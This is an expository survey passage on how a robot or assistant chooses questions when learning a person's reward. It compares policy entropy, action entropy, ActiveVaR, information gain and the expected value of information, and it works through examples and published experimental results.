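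Suppose half of the sampled rewards imply that a robot's owner would turn left at the kitchen door with probability 0.95, and the other half imply a probability of 0.05. With ten bins, half the samples fall in the top bin and half in the bottom one, so the policy entropy is 1 bit. At the garage door, both directions are equally good under every sampled reward, so every sample gives a probability of 0.5 and the policy entropy is zero. The robot can't predict the owner's choice at either door, but it would learn only from her choice at the kitchen door.

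In one test, Lopes and colleagues had a robot move along a line of 21 positions from −1 to 1, with the highest reward near 0.15. The robot was given that the reward was a quadratic function of position, but not where it peaked. After seeing the right action at three positions on each end, it queried positions 0, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, in that order, and had then found the optimal policy. Each reply showed which side of the queried position the peak was on, so the robot was in effect using the bisection method.

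In a 15 by 15 grid where only the goal's location was unknown, choosing queries by policy entropy took about a third as many samples as choosing them at random to reach the same error, averaged over 50 trials. But in a 10 by 10 grid where every cell had its own independent reward, it had no apparent advantage over random queries. Lopes and colleagues explain that a demonstration in one cell reveals too little about the others. They expected any rule for choosing queries to bring at best a mild improvement there.

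They also had to reduce computation. For a 100-state version of the goal-finding task, the Markov chain needed about 12,000 samples, each of which required solving a planning problem. A method that first found the most probable reward and then sampled only near it needed about 70. But the posterior may have several separate peaks, and a robot that samples around only one of them could find no disagreement about what to do in a state where the other peaks imply a different action.

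### A state where the choice is already clear

Bajgar and colleagues give an example in which policy entropy selects the wrong state to query. It has two states, Clear and Unclear, with two actions in each, and a demonstrator with $\beta = 2$. In Clear, action 1 pays either 5 or 7, with equal probability, and action 2 pays 1, so the robot knows that action 1 is better. In Unclear, each action independently pays 3 with probability 0.9 and 2 with probability 0.1, so the robot doesn't know which action is better or whether they are equally good.

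The demonstrator's probability of choosing action 1 in Clear depends on what it pays:

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-2(5-1)}}\approx 0.9997\qquad\text{or}\qquad\frac{1}{1+e^{-2(7-1)}}\approx 0.99999.$$

These are two different values with equal probability, so the policy entropy is 1 bit. In Unclear, the probability of action 1 is 0.5 if the payments are equal, which has a probability of 0.82. It is 0.88 if action 1 pays more and 0.12 if action 2 does, and each of these cases has a probability of 0.09. The policy entropy is therefore

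$$-0.82\log_2 0.82 - 2\times 0.09\log_2 0.09\approx 0.86\text{ bits},$$

and the robot asks about Clear.

Bajgar and colleagues present this as a mistake for a robot that wants a good policy, but it is also a mistake for a researcher who only wants to know the reward. The demonstrator would choose action 2 in Clear about once in 5,900 times, so a single reply there can hardly distinguish a reward of 5 from a reward of 7, and would provide only about 0.00015 bits of information about the reward. A reply in Unclear would provide about 0.085 bits and reduce the expected loss there from 0.09 to about 0.02. Policy entropy measures how uncertain the robot is about the demonstrator's action probabilities, but the robot sees only one action per reply.

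The calculation treats 0.9997 and 0.99999 as separate outcomes, but the rule that Lopes and colleagues proposed sorts probabilities into bins. With the ten bins that Bajgar and colleagues used in their own experiments, both values fall between 0.9 and 1, so the policy entropy of Clear is zero and the robot correctly asks about Unclear. Separating the two values would take nearly 3,000 bins.

Bins don't remove the underlying problem, though. If action 1 in Clear had a reward of 1.3 or 2 instead of 5 or 7, the demonstrator would choose it with a probability of about 0.65 or 0.88. These probabilities fall in different bins even with only ten bins, so the policy entropy is 1 bit again and the robot asks about Clear. A reply would now have an information gain of about 0.06 bits, but action 1 would still be the better choice whatever the reply.

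### Action entropy

In 2023, Sehee Kweon, Himchan Hwang and Frank Park proposed a rule for robots that ask for whole trajectories. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes it as the only earlier rule of this kind known to its authors. The robot averages the demonstrator's action probabilities over the reward posterior to get a prediction $\hat p(a\mid s)$. It then imagines trajectories from each possible starting state $s_0$ and adds up the entropy of its predictions along the way:

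$$\text{score}(s_0) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[\sum_{s_t\in\tau}H\big(\hat p(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\,\Big|\,s_0\Big].$$

The robot asks for a demonstration from the starting state with the highest score. If it asks for single actions, each state's score is its action entropy.

For a single action, action entropy is the information gain plus the randomness that would remain in the demonstrator's choice if the robot knew the reward:

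$$H\big(\hat p(\cdot\mid s)\big) = \mathrm{IG}(s) + \mathbb{E}_{R\mid D}\Big[H\big(P(\cdot\mid s,R)\big)\Big],$$

where $\mathrm{IG}(s)$ is the information gain about the reward from seeing the demonstrator act in state $s$. At both the kitchen door and the garage door, the robot predicts "left" with probability 0.5, so the action entropy is 1 bit. At the kitchen door, 0.71 bits of this is information gain. At the garage door, all of it is randomness.

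If the demonstrator almost always takes the best action and each state has only one best action, the second term is close to zero. Action entropy is then nearly the same as information gain and should be a good way to choose queries. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling* (2018) used it for single actions in randomly generated decision processes. Over 200 runs, the learner needed fewer demonstrations than with random queries, but this was also true with the other active rules in the comparison. The result therefore supports choosing queries actively more than action entropy in particular.

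### The jail

Bajgar and colleagues built a 6 by 6 gridworld with a jail in one corner to test what happens when several actions are equally good. The agent has five actions (move in one of four directions or stay put), none of which lets it leave the jail. The other cells are a goal worth 100, neutral cells worth −1, and cells of mud, water and lava. The learner knows that each of these three obstacle types has a reward between −100 and 0 and has to infer the values from demonstrations.

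All five actions in the jail have the same result, so a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator chooses each with probability 0.2. The action entropy is $\log_2 5\approx 2.32$ bits, the maximum for five actions. Every step of a trajectory that starts in the jail adds 2.32 bits to the score. But the demonstrator's actions there have the same probability under every reward function, so observing them doesn't change the posterior. The scores therefore stay the same, and the robot asks about the jail again.

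In the experiment, the learner that used action entropy did query the jail every time, and it learned nothing useful. Bajgar and colleagues propose two other rules, one that maximises information gain about the reward and one that maximises it about the policy's loss. Learners using either rule found an optimal policy within ten demonstrations in all 16 runs.

A designer could avoid this failure by forbidding queries in the jail, but equally good actions are common in other states too. A robot that has to cross an open floor to the north-east can often start by going north or east with the same result. If three actions in a state are equally good and the rest are terrible, the action entropy is about 1.58 bits, which is higher than the 1 bit for a state where one of two actions is right and the robot has no idea which. States where the task has ended cause the same problem, since no action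 has an effect there.

The problem also appeared in a random 8 by 8 gridworld with no jail. The learner using action entropy nearly stopped improving after about 50 queries, because it kept querying states with several similarly good actions.

Policy entropy would not get stuck in the jail, since every sampled reward gives each action a probability of 0.2. ActiveVaR would not either, because the policy loss from the jail is always zero.

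### ActiveVaR

Neither kind of entropy measures how much reward a mistake would lose. Suppose a demonstrator nearly always chooses the better of two actions. In one state, the robot gives each action a 50% chance of being the better one, and a wrong choice would lose 1 unit of reward. In another, it gives one action a 90% chance, but a wrong choice would lose 100. The policy entropy is 1 bit in the first state and 0.47 bits in the second. If the robot chooses by policy entropy, it asks for a demonstration in the first state, even though its expected loss is 0.5 there and 10 in the second.

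Brown, Cui and Niekum designed ActiveVaR to put queries where the possible loss is high. They introduced it in 2018 in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. For each state $s$ and each reward sampled from the posterior, the robot computes how much the MAP policy would lose by starting in $s$. It then asks about the state where the VaR of this loss is highest:

$$s_{\text{query}} = \arg\max_s\,\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha\big(V_R^*(s)-V_R^{\pi_{\mathrm{MAP}}}(s)\big).$$

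After each reply, the robot updates its posterior and repeats the calculation until the highest VaR is below a threshold. In the example above, the 0.95-VaR is 1 in the first state and 100 in the second, so ActiveVaR queries the second.

Brown, Cui and Niekum use a small grid of white, yellow, green and blue cells to illustrate how ActiveVaR differs from policy entropy. (They call the score used by Lopes and colleagues "action entropy", but it is the policy entropy defined above.) After one demonstration that ends in a green cell, both rules select the white cell in the bottom right corner for the first query. For the second, policy entropy selects another cell next to a blue one, although blue, like the metal strip in front of the cupboard, can't be avoided from the right-hand side. ActiveVaR selects a cell next to a yellow one.

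### ActiveVaR's experiments

The main comparison used simulated 8 by 8 gridworlds in which 48 random features determined the reward. At each step, the learner chose a state and received the right action for it. ActiveVaR reduced the average policy loss faster than both random queries and policy entropy. With 48 unknown weights for 64 cells, these worlds have little of the structure that helped policy entropy find a goal in the 2009 experiments, so the test was hard for policy entropy. ActiveVaR also uses policy loss to choose its queries, so the result doesn't show which rule's queries revealed more about the reward.

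Brown, Cui and Niekum then applied ActiveVaR to setting a table. In one task, the robot had to put a vase in the centre of the table without placing it on any of the four objects already there. In the other, it had to put a spoon in a bowl with six other objects nearby. The unknown reward was a weighted sum of smooth bumps centred on the objects and on nine fixed points on the table. After a first demonstration, the robot generated 50 hypothetical arrangements, each with one object moved, and requested a demonstration in the one where the 0.95-VaR of its placement error was highest.

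Over 100 trials, these queries led to smaller placement errors on 200 test arrangements than random queries did, in both tasks. The VaR bound also stayed above the actual worst-case error and became tighter with more demonstrations. Brown, Cui and Niekum could run so many trials because a program with a known reward gave the demonstrations. They used the physical robot only to check the learned rewards afterwards. Random queries were the only alternative tested, so the comparison doesn't show whether policy entropy or information gain would have done as well.

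The researchers tested ActiveVaR in a driving simulator with no known reward, giving the demonstrations themselves by steering the car with a keyboard. As they gave more, ActiveVaR's queries moved towards rarer traffic situations that the demonstrations hadn't covered. This pattern is sensible, but the test had no measure of success.

ActiveVaR's largest reported advantage comes from a grid designed to make useful queries rare. In the ordinary gridworlds, it was only modestly better than random queries when the robot asked people to judge its trajectories. Brown, Cui and Niekum thought this was because nearly every state was informative, so a random choice was usually good enough. ActiveVaR's advantage was much larger when they tried an environment with sparse features and rewards and only a few informative starting states. In a similar environment where the robot could start in any state,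 random queries needed on average 3.45 times as many demonstrations as ActiveVaR to bring the worst-case loss below 0.01.

That figure depends on the environment chosen and on a measure that ActiveVaR is designed to reduce. It is a fair estimate of the benefit when demonstrations in most states would provide no useful information and a failure in any state matters, but not in an ordinary task, where the same researchers found a smaller benefit.

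### Maximising information about the reward

Information gain did better in one experiment in the same paper. The competing method there was ARC, an information-gain method from Cui and Niekum's *Active Reward Learning from Critiques*. They designed it for people who find it hard to name the right action for a robot in an isolated situation. The robot shows a trajectory, the person divides it into good and bad segments, and each action takes the label of its segment.

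To choose a trajectory, ARC estimates how much each label would change the reward posterior. For a given state and action, it draws one new set of posterior samples assuming the person labels the action "good" and another assuming the person labels it "bad". It then measures the Kullback–Leibler divergence between each new posterior and the current one, and averages the two divergences, weighted by the probability of each label. This average is the information gain about the reward.

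There are too many possible trajectories to evaluate them all, so ARC takes its candidates from policies that are optimal for different sampled rewards. This also makes the candidates look purposeful to the person judging them. ARC estimates the gain from each step of a candidate, assuming the earlier steps received their most likely labels, and gives later steps less weight. The robot shows the candidate with the highest weighted total.

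Cui and Niekum include a small example, with queries about single actions in a 5 by 5 grid, that shows how loosely entropy and policy loss can be related:

| Iteration | Entropy of the reward posterior | Policy loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 231.58 | 32% |
| 2 | 159.88 | 28% |
| 3 | 151.70 | 24% |
| 4 | 150.42 | 0% |

Between the first and second iterations, the entropy fell by about 72 and the loss by 4 percentage points. Between the third and fourth, the entropy fell by only 1.3, but the loss fell from 24% to zero. Both measures fell throughout, but the size of the fall in entropy did not indicate how much the policy improved.

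When Brown, Cui and Niekum compared ActiveVaR with ARC, they had ActiveVaR find the state with the highest VaR and show the person what the MAP policy would do from there. Both methods showed eight-step trajectories in 8 by 8 gridworlds with 48 features. ARC reduced the policy loss more per query than ActiveVaR, which did better than random queries.

The difference in computation was enormous. One iteration took ARC 865.7 seconds on average, compared with 0.0101 seconds for ActiveVaR and 0.0015 for random queries. A person answering ten of ARC's queries would spend nearly two and a half hours waiting for them. (The paper's conclusion puts the difference at three orders of magnitude, but these times differ by a factor of about 86,000, which is nearly five.)

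ARC did better per query although it ignores policy loss. One possible reason is that ARC estimates what each reply would teach the robot, while ActiveVaR estimates only how bad the current policy might be. But ARC could also choose among trajectories that many different rewards would produce, while ActiveVaR always showed its own current policy. The experiment can't separate the effect of the measure from that of this wider choice.

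The long waits also come more from ARC than from information gain. ARC runs its sampler again for every label it considers. The newer rules that Bajgar and colleagues tested estimate information gain from the reward samples the robot already has. Drawing those samples took from five seconds to about five minutes per query, depending on the environment, and choosing a query added negligible time for every rule they tried. Their grids were small and their queries asked for demonstrations rather than critiques, but computing time is a weaker argument for ActiveVaR than it was in 2018.

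### When the highest VaR is in the wrong place

ActiveVaR's score for a starting state includes reward the robot could lose through a much later decision, although it may be more useful to ask about that later decision. Bajgar and colleagues illustrate the problem with a two-step task. In the first state, one action gives a reward of 2 and the other −2, and both lead to the second state. There, one action gives 10 and the other −10, and both end the task. The robot knows these amounts but has no idea which action gives which.

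Suppose the robot picks one action in each state. A wrong choice in the second state loses $10-(-10) = 20$. This has a probability of one half, so the 0.95-VaR there is 20. From the first state, the robot can lose 4 on the first choice and $20\gamma$ on the second. Both choices are wrong with probability 1/4, so the 0.95-VaR is $4+20\gamma$. ActiveVaR asks about the first state when

$$4+20\gamma > 20,\qquad\text{that is, when }\gamma > 0.8.$$

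Bajgar and colleagues give the VaRs as $2+10\gamma$ and 10, but both should be twice as large. Their paper assumes a policy that picks a definite action in each state, and for such a policy these figures are the expected losses. They would be the correct VaRs for a policy that chooses at random, because its average loss is always exactly that much. Doubling both VaRs does not change the condition $\gamma > 0.8$.

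To see what each query is worth, assume that the task is equally likely to start in either state and that a reply always reveals the better action. The expected loss before any query is

$$\tfrac12(2+10\gamma)+\tfrac12(10) = 6+5\gamma.$$

One version of the paper gives this sum as $6+10\gamma$, apparently by mistake. Bajgar and colleagues leave it unsimplified in the version published in the conference proceedings, where the terms agree with $6+5\gamma$. A query about the first state removes the expected loss of 2 from the first choice, which leaves $5+5\gamma$. A query about the second state leaves only that loss of 2, and only when the task starts in the first state, so the expected loss falls to 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the figures are:

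| | Ask about the first state | Ask about the second state |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95-VaR before the query | 22 | 20 |
| Expected loss before the query | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| Expected loss after the query | 9.5 | 1 |

ActiveVaR first chooses the query that removes 1 unit of expected loss over the one that removes 9.5. Once the robot has learned the right action in the first state, the VaR there falls to $20\gamma = 18$, and ActiveVaR queries the second state next. After these two queries the robot has all the information it needs, so the mistake matters only if the person stops answering after one.

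Bajgar and colleagues point out that the robot could avoid the problem by scoring each state by its immediate regret, which is the loss from taking the policy's action in that state and acting optimally afterwards. The VaR of the immediate regret is 4 in the first state and 20 in the second, so the robot would start with the second.

A different arrangement could trap ActiveVaR permanently. Suppose a robot starts in a lift that takes it to one of two floors at random, whichever button it presses. On each floor, its policy has a 3% chance of losing 100, and the two risks are independent. The 0.95-VaR on either floor is zero, because the chance of a loss there is below 0.05. From the lift, the robot's expected loss depends on both floors, and the probability that at least one is bad is $1-0.97^2\approx 0.059$. That is above 0.05, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ the 0.95-VaR in the lift is $0.9\times\tfrac12\times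 100 = 45$.

Under ActiveVaR, the robot therefore asks which button to press. The buttons all do the same thing, so the reply doesn't change the posterior and the robot asks again. This is another form of the jail problem. Using immediate regret instead would stop the repeated question, since no button is better than another. But the 0.95-VaR of immediate regret is zero in all three states, so the robot would have no reason to ask about either floor. Asking for a whole trajectory from the lift would work, because the person would go on to show the robot what to do on one of the floors.

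The trap requires separate risks that are each too improbable to affect the VaR but together are probable enough to do so. Such cases may be uncommon, and ActiveVaR didn't get stuck this way in any of the published tests. Bajgar and colleagues call their two-step example a possible conceptual objection and still consider ActiveVaR "a strong option". Their experiments support that judgement, since in one of their two random gridworlds ActiveVaR roughly matched the rules they had designed to replace it.

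## Choosing questions by the expected value of the answer

ActiveVaR has a robot ask about the states where it could lose the most, whether or not an answer would reduce the loss. A robot that uses the expected value of information (EVOI) works out, before asking, what it would do after each possible answer and how much better off it would be.

Suppose a delivery robot can follow a garden path or cut across the lawn. The path is worth 0. The lawn is worth 3 if the owner doesn't mind and −5 if she does, and the robot assigns a probability of 0.6 that she doesn't mind. The expected value of the lawn is then −0.2, so the robot would take the path.

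It could also ask her first, knowing that she gives the wrong answer one time in ten. It expects her to say that she doesn't mind with probability 0.58. The probability that she really doesn't mind would then rise to 0.93, the lawn would be worth about 2.45, and the robot would cross it. If she said that she did mind, the robot would take the path and get 0. Asking therefore leads to an average of $0.58\times 2.45\approx 1.42$, compared with 0 for acting immediately, so the EVOI is 1.42. The robot should ask if the question costs less than that. (A fully reliable answer would be worth 1.8, the EVPI.)

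In a task with many steps, each possible reply requires a new plan. The learner reweights its sampled rewards by how probable each one makes the reply, averages them and plans for the average. After doing this for every reply to every question, it asks the question whose EVOI exceeds its cost by the most. If no question's EVOI exceeds its cost, the learner acts without asking.

### From Howard to unknown rewards

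The usual reference for the value of information is Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966). *Model based Bayesian Exploration* (Dearden, Friedman and Andre, 2013; first published in 1999) applied the idea to Markov decision processes with unknown rewards and transitions. Its agent has nobody to ask and learns by trying actions, so it gives up reward to gain information.

Suppose the agent could learn the true Q-value $x$ of an action $a$. Let $\bar q_1$ and $\bar q_2$ be the expected Q-values of the actions it currently considers best and second best. The knowledge helps only if it changes the agent's choice:

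$$\mathrm{Gain}_a(x)=\begin{cases}\bar q_2-x & \text{if } a \text{ is the current best and } x<\bar q_2,\\ x-\bar q_1 & \text{if } a \text{ is any other action and } x>\bar q_1,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The agent averages this gain over its belief about $x$, adds the result to the action's expected Q-value, and takes the action with the highest total. Suppose action A is worth 5 for certain and B is equally likely to be worth 8 or 0. Learning B's value gains the agent 3 half the time, or 1.5 on average. B's total is $4+1.5=5.5$, so the agent tries B, although A has the higher expected Q-value. The 1.5 is an upper limit on the expected gain from what the agent learns in one trial, because a single trial may not reveal the Q-value exactly.

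In 2011, Robert Cohn, Edmund Durfee and Satinder Singh applied this reasoning to a robot that asks a person which action to take. They used expected myopic gain, the rise in value the robot expects from one reply if it asks nothing afterwards. As Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh explain in *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (2023), Cohn and his colleagues assumed that the robot could move to any state to ask about it.

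### Rewards that every policy collects

Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, study a setting where an agent can easily use queries to learn things that don't change its policy. The agent collects reward at every step but sees the amount only if it pays a query cost $c$. It tries to maximise total reward minus total query costs, so knowing the reward function has no value in itself.

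Some states are unavoidable, like the opening position in chess. Their rewards can't affect which policy is best, as with the metal strip in front of the cupboard.

Krueger and colleagues built the long-Y environment to test this, a long corridor that forks at the end. Ideally, the agent queries only the two end states. It starts with an independent standard normal belief about the average reward in each state and assumes that each observed reward has a variance of 1 around that average. The first observation in any state therefore gives exactly half a bit of information about the reward, so information gain is the same in the corridor and at the ends. The EVOI of that observation is zero in the corridor. At either end it is about 0.28 per episode, because the agent would choose that end after a positive observation and the other end after a negative one.

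Their algorithms estimate the value of knowing a state's reward in two ways. "Greedy VOI" compares the agent's present policy with the one it would choose if it knew that reward. "Omniscient VOI" starts from an agent that knows every other reward, and measures what it would gain from this last one. With $E$ episodes left, the agent queries an action in a state up to

$$N = \frac{k\,E\,\mathrm{VOI}}{c}$$

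times, where $k$ sets how eager it is to query.

Krueger and colleagues ran the algorithms for 4,096 episodes with query costs of 1 and 10. In the long-Y environment, the VOI agents did better than the alternatives because they didn't query unavoidable states. In a ten-state chain with a reward only at the end, the VOI agents collected more reward, but their query costs were so high that they did worse overall. Agents that simulated different query limits and chose a single one for all states did better there. When queries were expensive, an agent that never queried also did well in the chain. Results in a small gridworld were similar to those in the chain.

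The formula helps explain why the agents queried too much. The experiments used $k=1$, so an agent could keep querying until its total query cost equaled the value of perfect knowledge of the reward over the remaining episodes. Querying only breaks even at that point, so the best time to stop is earlier. Krueger and colleagues suggest trying a smaller $k$ and warn against reading their results as a rigorous evaluation. The comparison supports skipping unavoidable states, but it doesn't test EVOI against its main alternative, because none of the agents chose queries by entropy or information gain.

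### Asking a driver to compare two actions

Myers and colleagues use EVOI to decide both when a robot should interrupt a person and what it should ask. The robot asks its questions while it works, and each one asks the person to choose between two actions. Before deployment, the robot trains on many versions of a task, each with its own reward function, and learns Q-values for all of them. It then keeps a posterior over which version the person has in mind.

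At each step, the robot computes the EVOI of asking about various pairs of actions. It predicts the replies with a Boltzmann-rational model of the person, and treats the action with the highest average Q-value as the best one. If the highest EVOI exceeds a threshold, the robot asks that question. (The formula printed in the paper finds the best action for each version of the task before averaging, which makes the EVOI of every question exactly zero. Their description in words matches the usual definition of EVOI.)

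Averaging Q-values across versions of the task assumes that the robot will know the right version from the next step onwards, which is too optimistic. The calculation also assumes that the robot will ask nothing else, which is too pessimistic. Myers and colleagues suggest that the errors from these two simplifications may partly cancel, because the robot will often be able to ask later, when the versions disagree. They leave a proper analysis to future work.

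They compared EVOI with random questions and with an uncertainty rule that asks when the Q-value of the best action has a high variance. In simulated driving and in a task where a robot arm pushes a block to an unknown goal, the robot scored higher with EVOI and asked fewer questions. They then had 22 people answer a simulated car's questions and rate it from 1 to 7:

| Measure | EVOI | Uncertainty | Random |
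|---|---|---|---|
| "Asked at the important decision points" | 5.32 | 4.00 | 4.23 |
| "Drove in the way I wanted" | 5.36 | 4.73 | 4.32 |
| Difference from preferred speed | 7.94% | 14.7% | 11.3% |
| Questions asked | 8.24 | 10.33 | 8.81 |
| Questions repeated on consecutive steps | 0.00 | 8.51 | 1.03 |

Survey respondents rated the EVOI car significantly higher than the random car on all five statements. They rated it significantly higher than the uncertainty car only on whether it asked at the important points.

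Most of the uncertainty car's questions were repeats, probably because a comparison can show which of two actions is better while leaving the car unsure how good either one is. The variance then stays above the threshold and the car asks again, much like the learner that kept querying the jail. An information-gain rule wouldn't necessarily make this mistake, since it also considers how much the car would learn from the answer. The study therefore shows an advantage over one simple measure of uncertainty, not over information gain or posterior entropy.

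### Two questions that are worthless separately

Computing EVOI one question at a time has a serious weakness. Suppose a robot can take a new route or stay where it is. The route's reward depends on the signs of two weights in the reward function, each equally likely to be positive or negative. The reward is 1 if the signs match and −2 if they differ, while staying gives 0. The route's expected reward is $\tfrac12(1)+\tfrac12(-2)=-0.5$, so the robot stays.

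If the robot learns one weight's sign, the other weight's sign is still equally likely to match or differ. The route's expected value is still −0.5, so the robot stays, and the EVOI of asking about either sign alone is zero. But if the robot learns both signs, it can take the route only when they match, which happens half the time, so the two answers together are worth 0.5. A robot that evaluates each question separately, and asks only if the EVOI exceeds the penalty for asking, will never ask about either sign, however small the penalty.

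Information gain doesn't have this problem here. Learning each sign provides 1 bit, so a robot that always asks the most informative question will soon know both. EVOI, by contrast, doesn't have diminishing returns even when the questions are chosen in advance.

Yet choosing by information gain leads to the right pair only because there is nothing else to ask about. If the reward function has ten more weights of unknown sign that don't affect the route, each of the twelve questions provides 1 bit. A robot that picks among them at random needs about 8.7 questions on average to learn both signs that matter. With a penalty of 0.1 per question, it would lose about 0.87 to gain 0.5. It would also have no reason to stop there, since each remaining question still provides 1 bit.

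A designer can sometimes avoid the difficulty by allowing a better question. "Do the weights have the same sign?" has an information gain of 1 bit and an EVOI of 0.5. So does "Would you rather I took the route or stayed?", the kind of comparison Myers and colleagues use. But the comparison works only if the person can judge the route as a whole. For example, an engineer might know whether a reward should increase with speed without knowing how a complicated route compares with standing still.

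The omniscient estimate used by Krueger and colleagues also handles this case. An agent that knows every other sign gains 0.5 from learning the last one that matters, so it gives each relevant question a value of 0.5 and each of the ten irrelevant ones zero. But it fails when two questions reveal the same fact, because each adds nothing once the agent knows the answer to the other. Both then get a value of zero, even if the fact is important.

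### Looking further ahead

The general solution is to account for every question the learner might ask later when valuing the current one. Suppose asking each sign question lowers utility by 0.1. After either reply to the first, the second has an EVOI of 0.5, so asking both has a net value of $0.5-0.2=0.3$. A robot that looks two questions ahead would therefore ask both.

Choosing questions this way can take a lot of computation. With $m$ possible questions and $r$ possible replies to each, looking $d$ questions ahead requires computing about $(mr)^d$ plans. For 20 yes-or-no questions, that is 40 plans for one question ahead, 1,600 for two and 64,000 for three. If each plan takes a second to compute, a robot that looks three questions ahead will need almost 18 hours to choose its first question.

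Evaluating questions in batches is faster. The learner chooses a set of questions, considers every combination of replies and plans once for each combination. With the same 20 questions, there are 190 pairs with four combinations of replies each, which makes 760 plans. Sets of three require 9,120 plans. Batch evaluation would find the value of 0.5 in the two-sign problem.

A learner that asks its questions in a batch can't use one reply to decide whether to ask the next. Suppose the route's reward is 1 if both weights are positive and −2 otherwise. Knowing both signs has an expected value of 0.25. If each question reduces that value by 0.1, a batch of two has a net value of 0.05. A learner that asks them in turn can stop if the first weight is negative, so it asks 1.5 questions on average, for a net value of 0.10.

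The same problem arises when a learner needs many noisy observations to change its decision. Krueger and colleagues discuss it for bandit problems, in which an agent chooses repeatedly between options with unknown average rewards. One more observation rarely changes which option looks best, so an agent that values observations one at a time stops requesting them too early. An exact solution is possible when each choice has only two outcomes, a win or a loss, but with $K$ options and $n$ rounds the agent has to consider on the order of $n^{2K}$ situations. For the six options and 10,000 rounds in one of their experiments, that is $10^{48}$.

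One proposed shortcut treats a run of observations as a batch. The agent estimates how many observations in a row it would take for the second-best option to catch up with the best. It makes the next observation only if the total query cost of that run would be less than a set multiple of the loss it expects from committing permanently to the current best option. At query costs of 2 and 50, this method never quite beat the best alternative, but its performance varied less between the two costs.

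### A tree search that scores questions by entropy

Another way to look further ahead is to explore only the most promising sequences of questions. *Feedback-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search for Efficient Information Seeking in Goal-Oriented Conversations* (Chopra and Shah, 2025) does this with a score based on entropy instead of the value of acting. In its system, MISQ-HF, a language model questions a user to find out which of a list of possibilities is true, such as which illness a patient has or which part of a car is faulty.

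The model proposes three yes-or-no questions at a time and sorts the remaining possibilities by the answer each would produce. If a share $p$ of them would lead to "yes", the question's score is

$$\frac{-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)}{1+|2p-1|/\lambda},$$

with $\lambda=0.4$ in the experiments. The numerator is the information gain if all possibilities are equally likely. The denominator penalises uneven splits further, so a question that divides the list in half scores 1, while one that divides it three to one scores 0.36, although its information gain is 0.81 bits.

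The system adds up these scores along possible conversations. Monte Carlo tree search mostly explores branches that have scored well so far, and here it simulates up to three levels beyond the question being considered. MISQ-HF also gives a bonus to questions that led to the right answer in similar earlier cases.

Chopra and Shah compared it with simply prompting the model to ask questions, and with Uncertainty of Thoughts, an earlier system that also scores questions by entropy but searches the tree exhaustively. With GPT-4o asking the questions and another language model playing the user, the success rates were:

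| Task | Direct prompting | Uncertainty of Thoughts | MISQ-HF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, 5 diseases | 73.07% | 82.69% | 99.03% |
| Diagnosis, 15 diseases | 81.27% | 88.79% | 90.30% |
| Troubleshooting, 153 faults | 43.79% | 59.47% | 72.54% |

In troubleshooting, MISQ-HF averaged 2.94 language model calls per conversation to generate questions, compared with 41.86 for Uncertainty of Thoughts. Its successful conversations were longer, at 10.36 turns instead of 8.14. A version without the bonus also did better than both alternatives at 20 Questions, identifying 85.58% of targets from a list of 111 items, compared with 74.77% for Uncertainty of Thoughts.

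These results show that a selective search can outperform an exhaustive one. No system in the comparison used EVOI, however, so we can't tell from them whether entropy is the right score. The tasks also suit entropy fairly well, since success means naming the right item and all wrong answers count as equally bad.

Doctors usually face a different problem, because some mistakes are much worse than others. Chopra and Shah illustrate their method with four possible illnesses, flu, pneumonia, enteritis and asthma. Asking about difficulty breathing separates pneumonia and asthma from the other two, so it scores 1. Suppose only pneumonia requires a particular drug, and the loss is 1 for giving the drug unnecessarily and 10 for failing to treat pneumonia. If the illnesses are equally likely, the best policy without any question is to give everyone the drug, with an expected loss of 0.75. The breathing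 question reduces this to 0.25, so its EVOI is 0.5. A question that singles out pneumonia scores only 0.36, but it would reduce the expected loss to zero, so its EVOI is 0.75.

### An assistant that weighs asking against acting

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues directly compare the value of an answer with information gain in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026). Their system, REVOIR, helps a language model decide whether to ask about an ambiguous request or act on it. One example is the question "Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th St?", which has different answers for the 1947 film and the 1994 remake.

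In the question-answering task, the model writes five interpretations of the request, weights them by how well they fit the conversation, and writes five clarifying questions. For each question, it simulates how a user with each interpretation in mind would reply, updates the weights and drafts an answer. It then scores the answer under every interpretation and averages the results. If the highest average, minus a penalty for the messages, exceeds the value of answering now, the model asks that question.

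Answering now can also provide valuable information, because a first attempt may reveal what users wanted if they can correct a wrong answer. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested this with Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, penalizing messages that exceeded a word limit, and tried several limits. At the highest limit, the model asked an average of 5.57 questions when its answer ended the conversation and 2.58 when users could correct it. Corrections brought the second figure to 3.85. At the lowest limit, allowing corrections raised the total slightly, from 1.94 to 2.24.

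In a second task, ADAPT, a household robot prepares breakfast for a simulated user with hidden preferences, such as for non-dairy milk. When REVOIR had examples of other users' preferences, it satisfied 56.0% of a new user's preferences after asking two questions on average. An assistant that always asked satisfied 50.8% after about 22 questions, and one trained specifically in when to ask satisfied 42.9% after 9.5.

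These figures came from a version of REVOIR that tracked each preference separately. A version that tracked whole sets of preferences satisfied 50.2% of preferences with examples and 33.0% without them. The latter is below the 36.8% for ReAct, which only prompts the model to alternate between reasoning and acting. Both versions compared the value of asking and acting in the same way, so much of the improvement came from how the system represented its beliefs. ADAPT also had no information-gain version for comparison.

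The question-answering task did include a variant of REVOIR, called REIGN, that uses log loss in place of the quality of the answer, so it values a reply by its information gain. Everything else stays the same, including the interpretations, candidate questions and message costs.

At the same word limits, REIGN asked more questions, up to 9.06 compared with REVOIR's 5.57. Part of this difference may come from the units, because REIGN subtracts message costs from a scaled entropy and REVOIR subtracts them from a score for answer quality. A fairer comparison takes settings where the two asked about the same number of questions. With Llama-3.1-8B and no corrections, there are three such pairs:

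| Questions asked: REVOIR | Questions asked: REIGN | Correctness: REVOIR | Correctness: REIGN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.94 | 1.96 | 0.5370 | 0.5258 |
| 3.95 | 3.81 | 0.5435 | 0.5313 |
| 5.18 | 5.32 | 0.5502 | 0.5397 |

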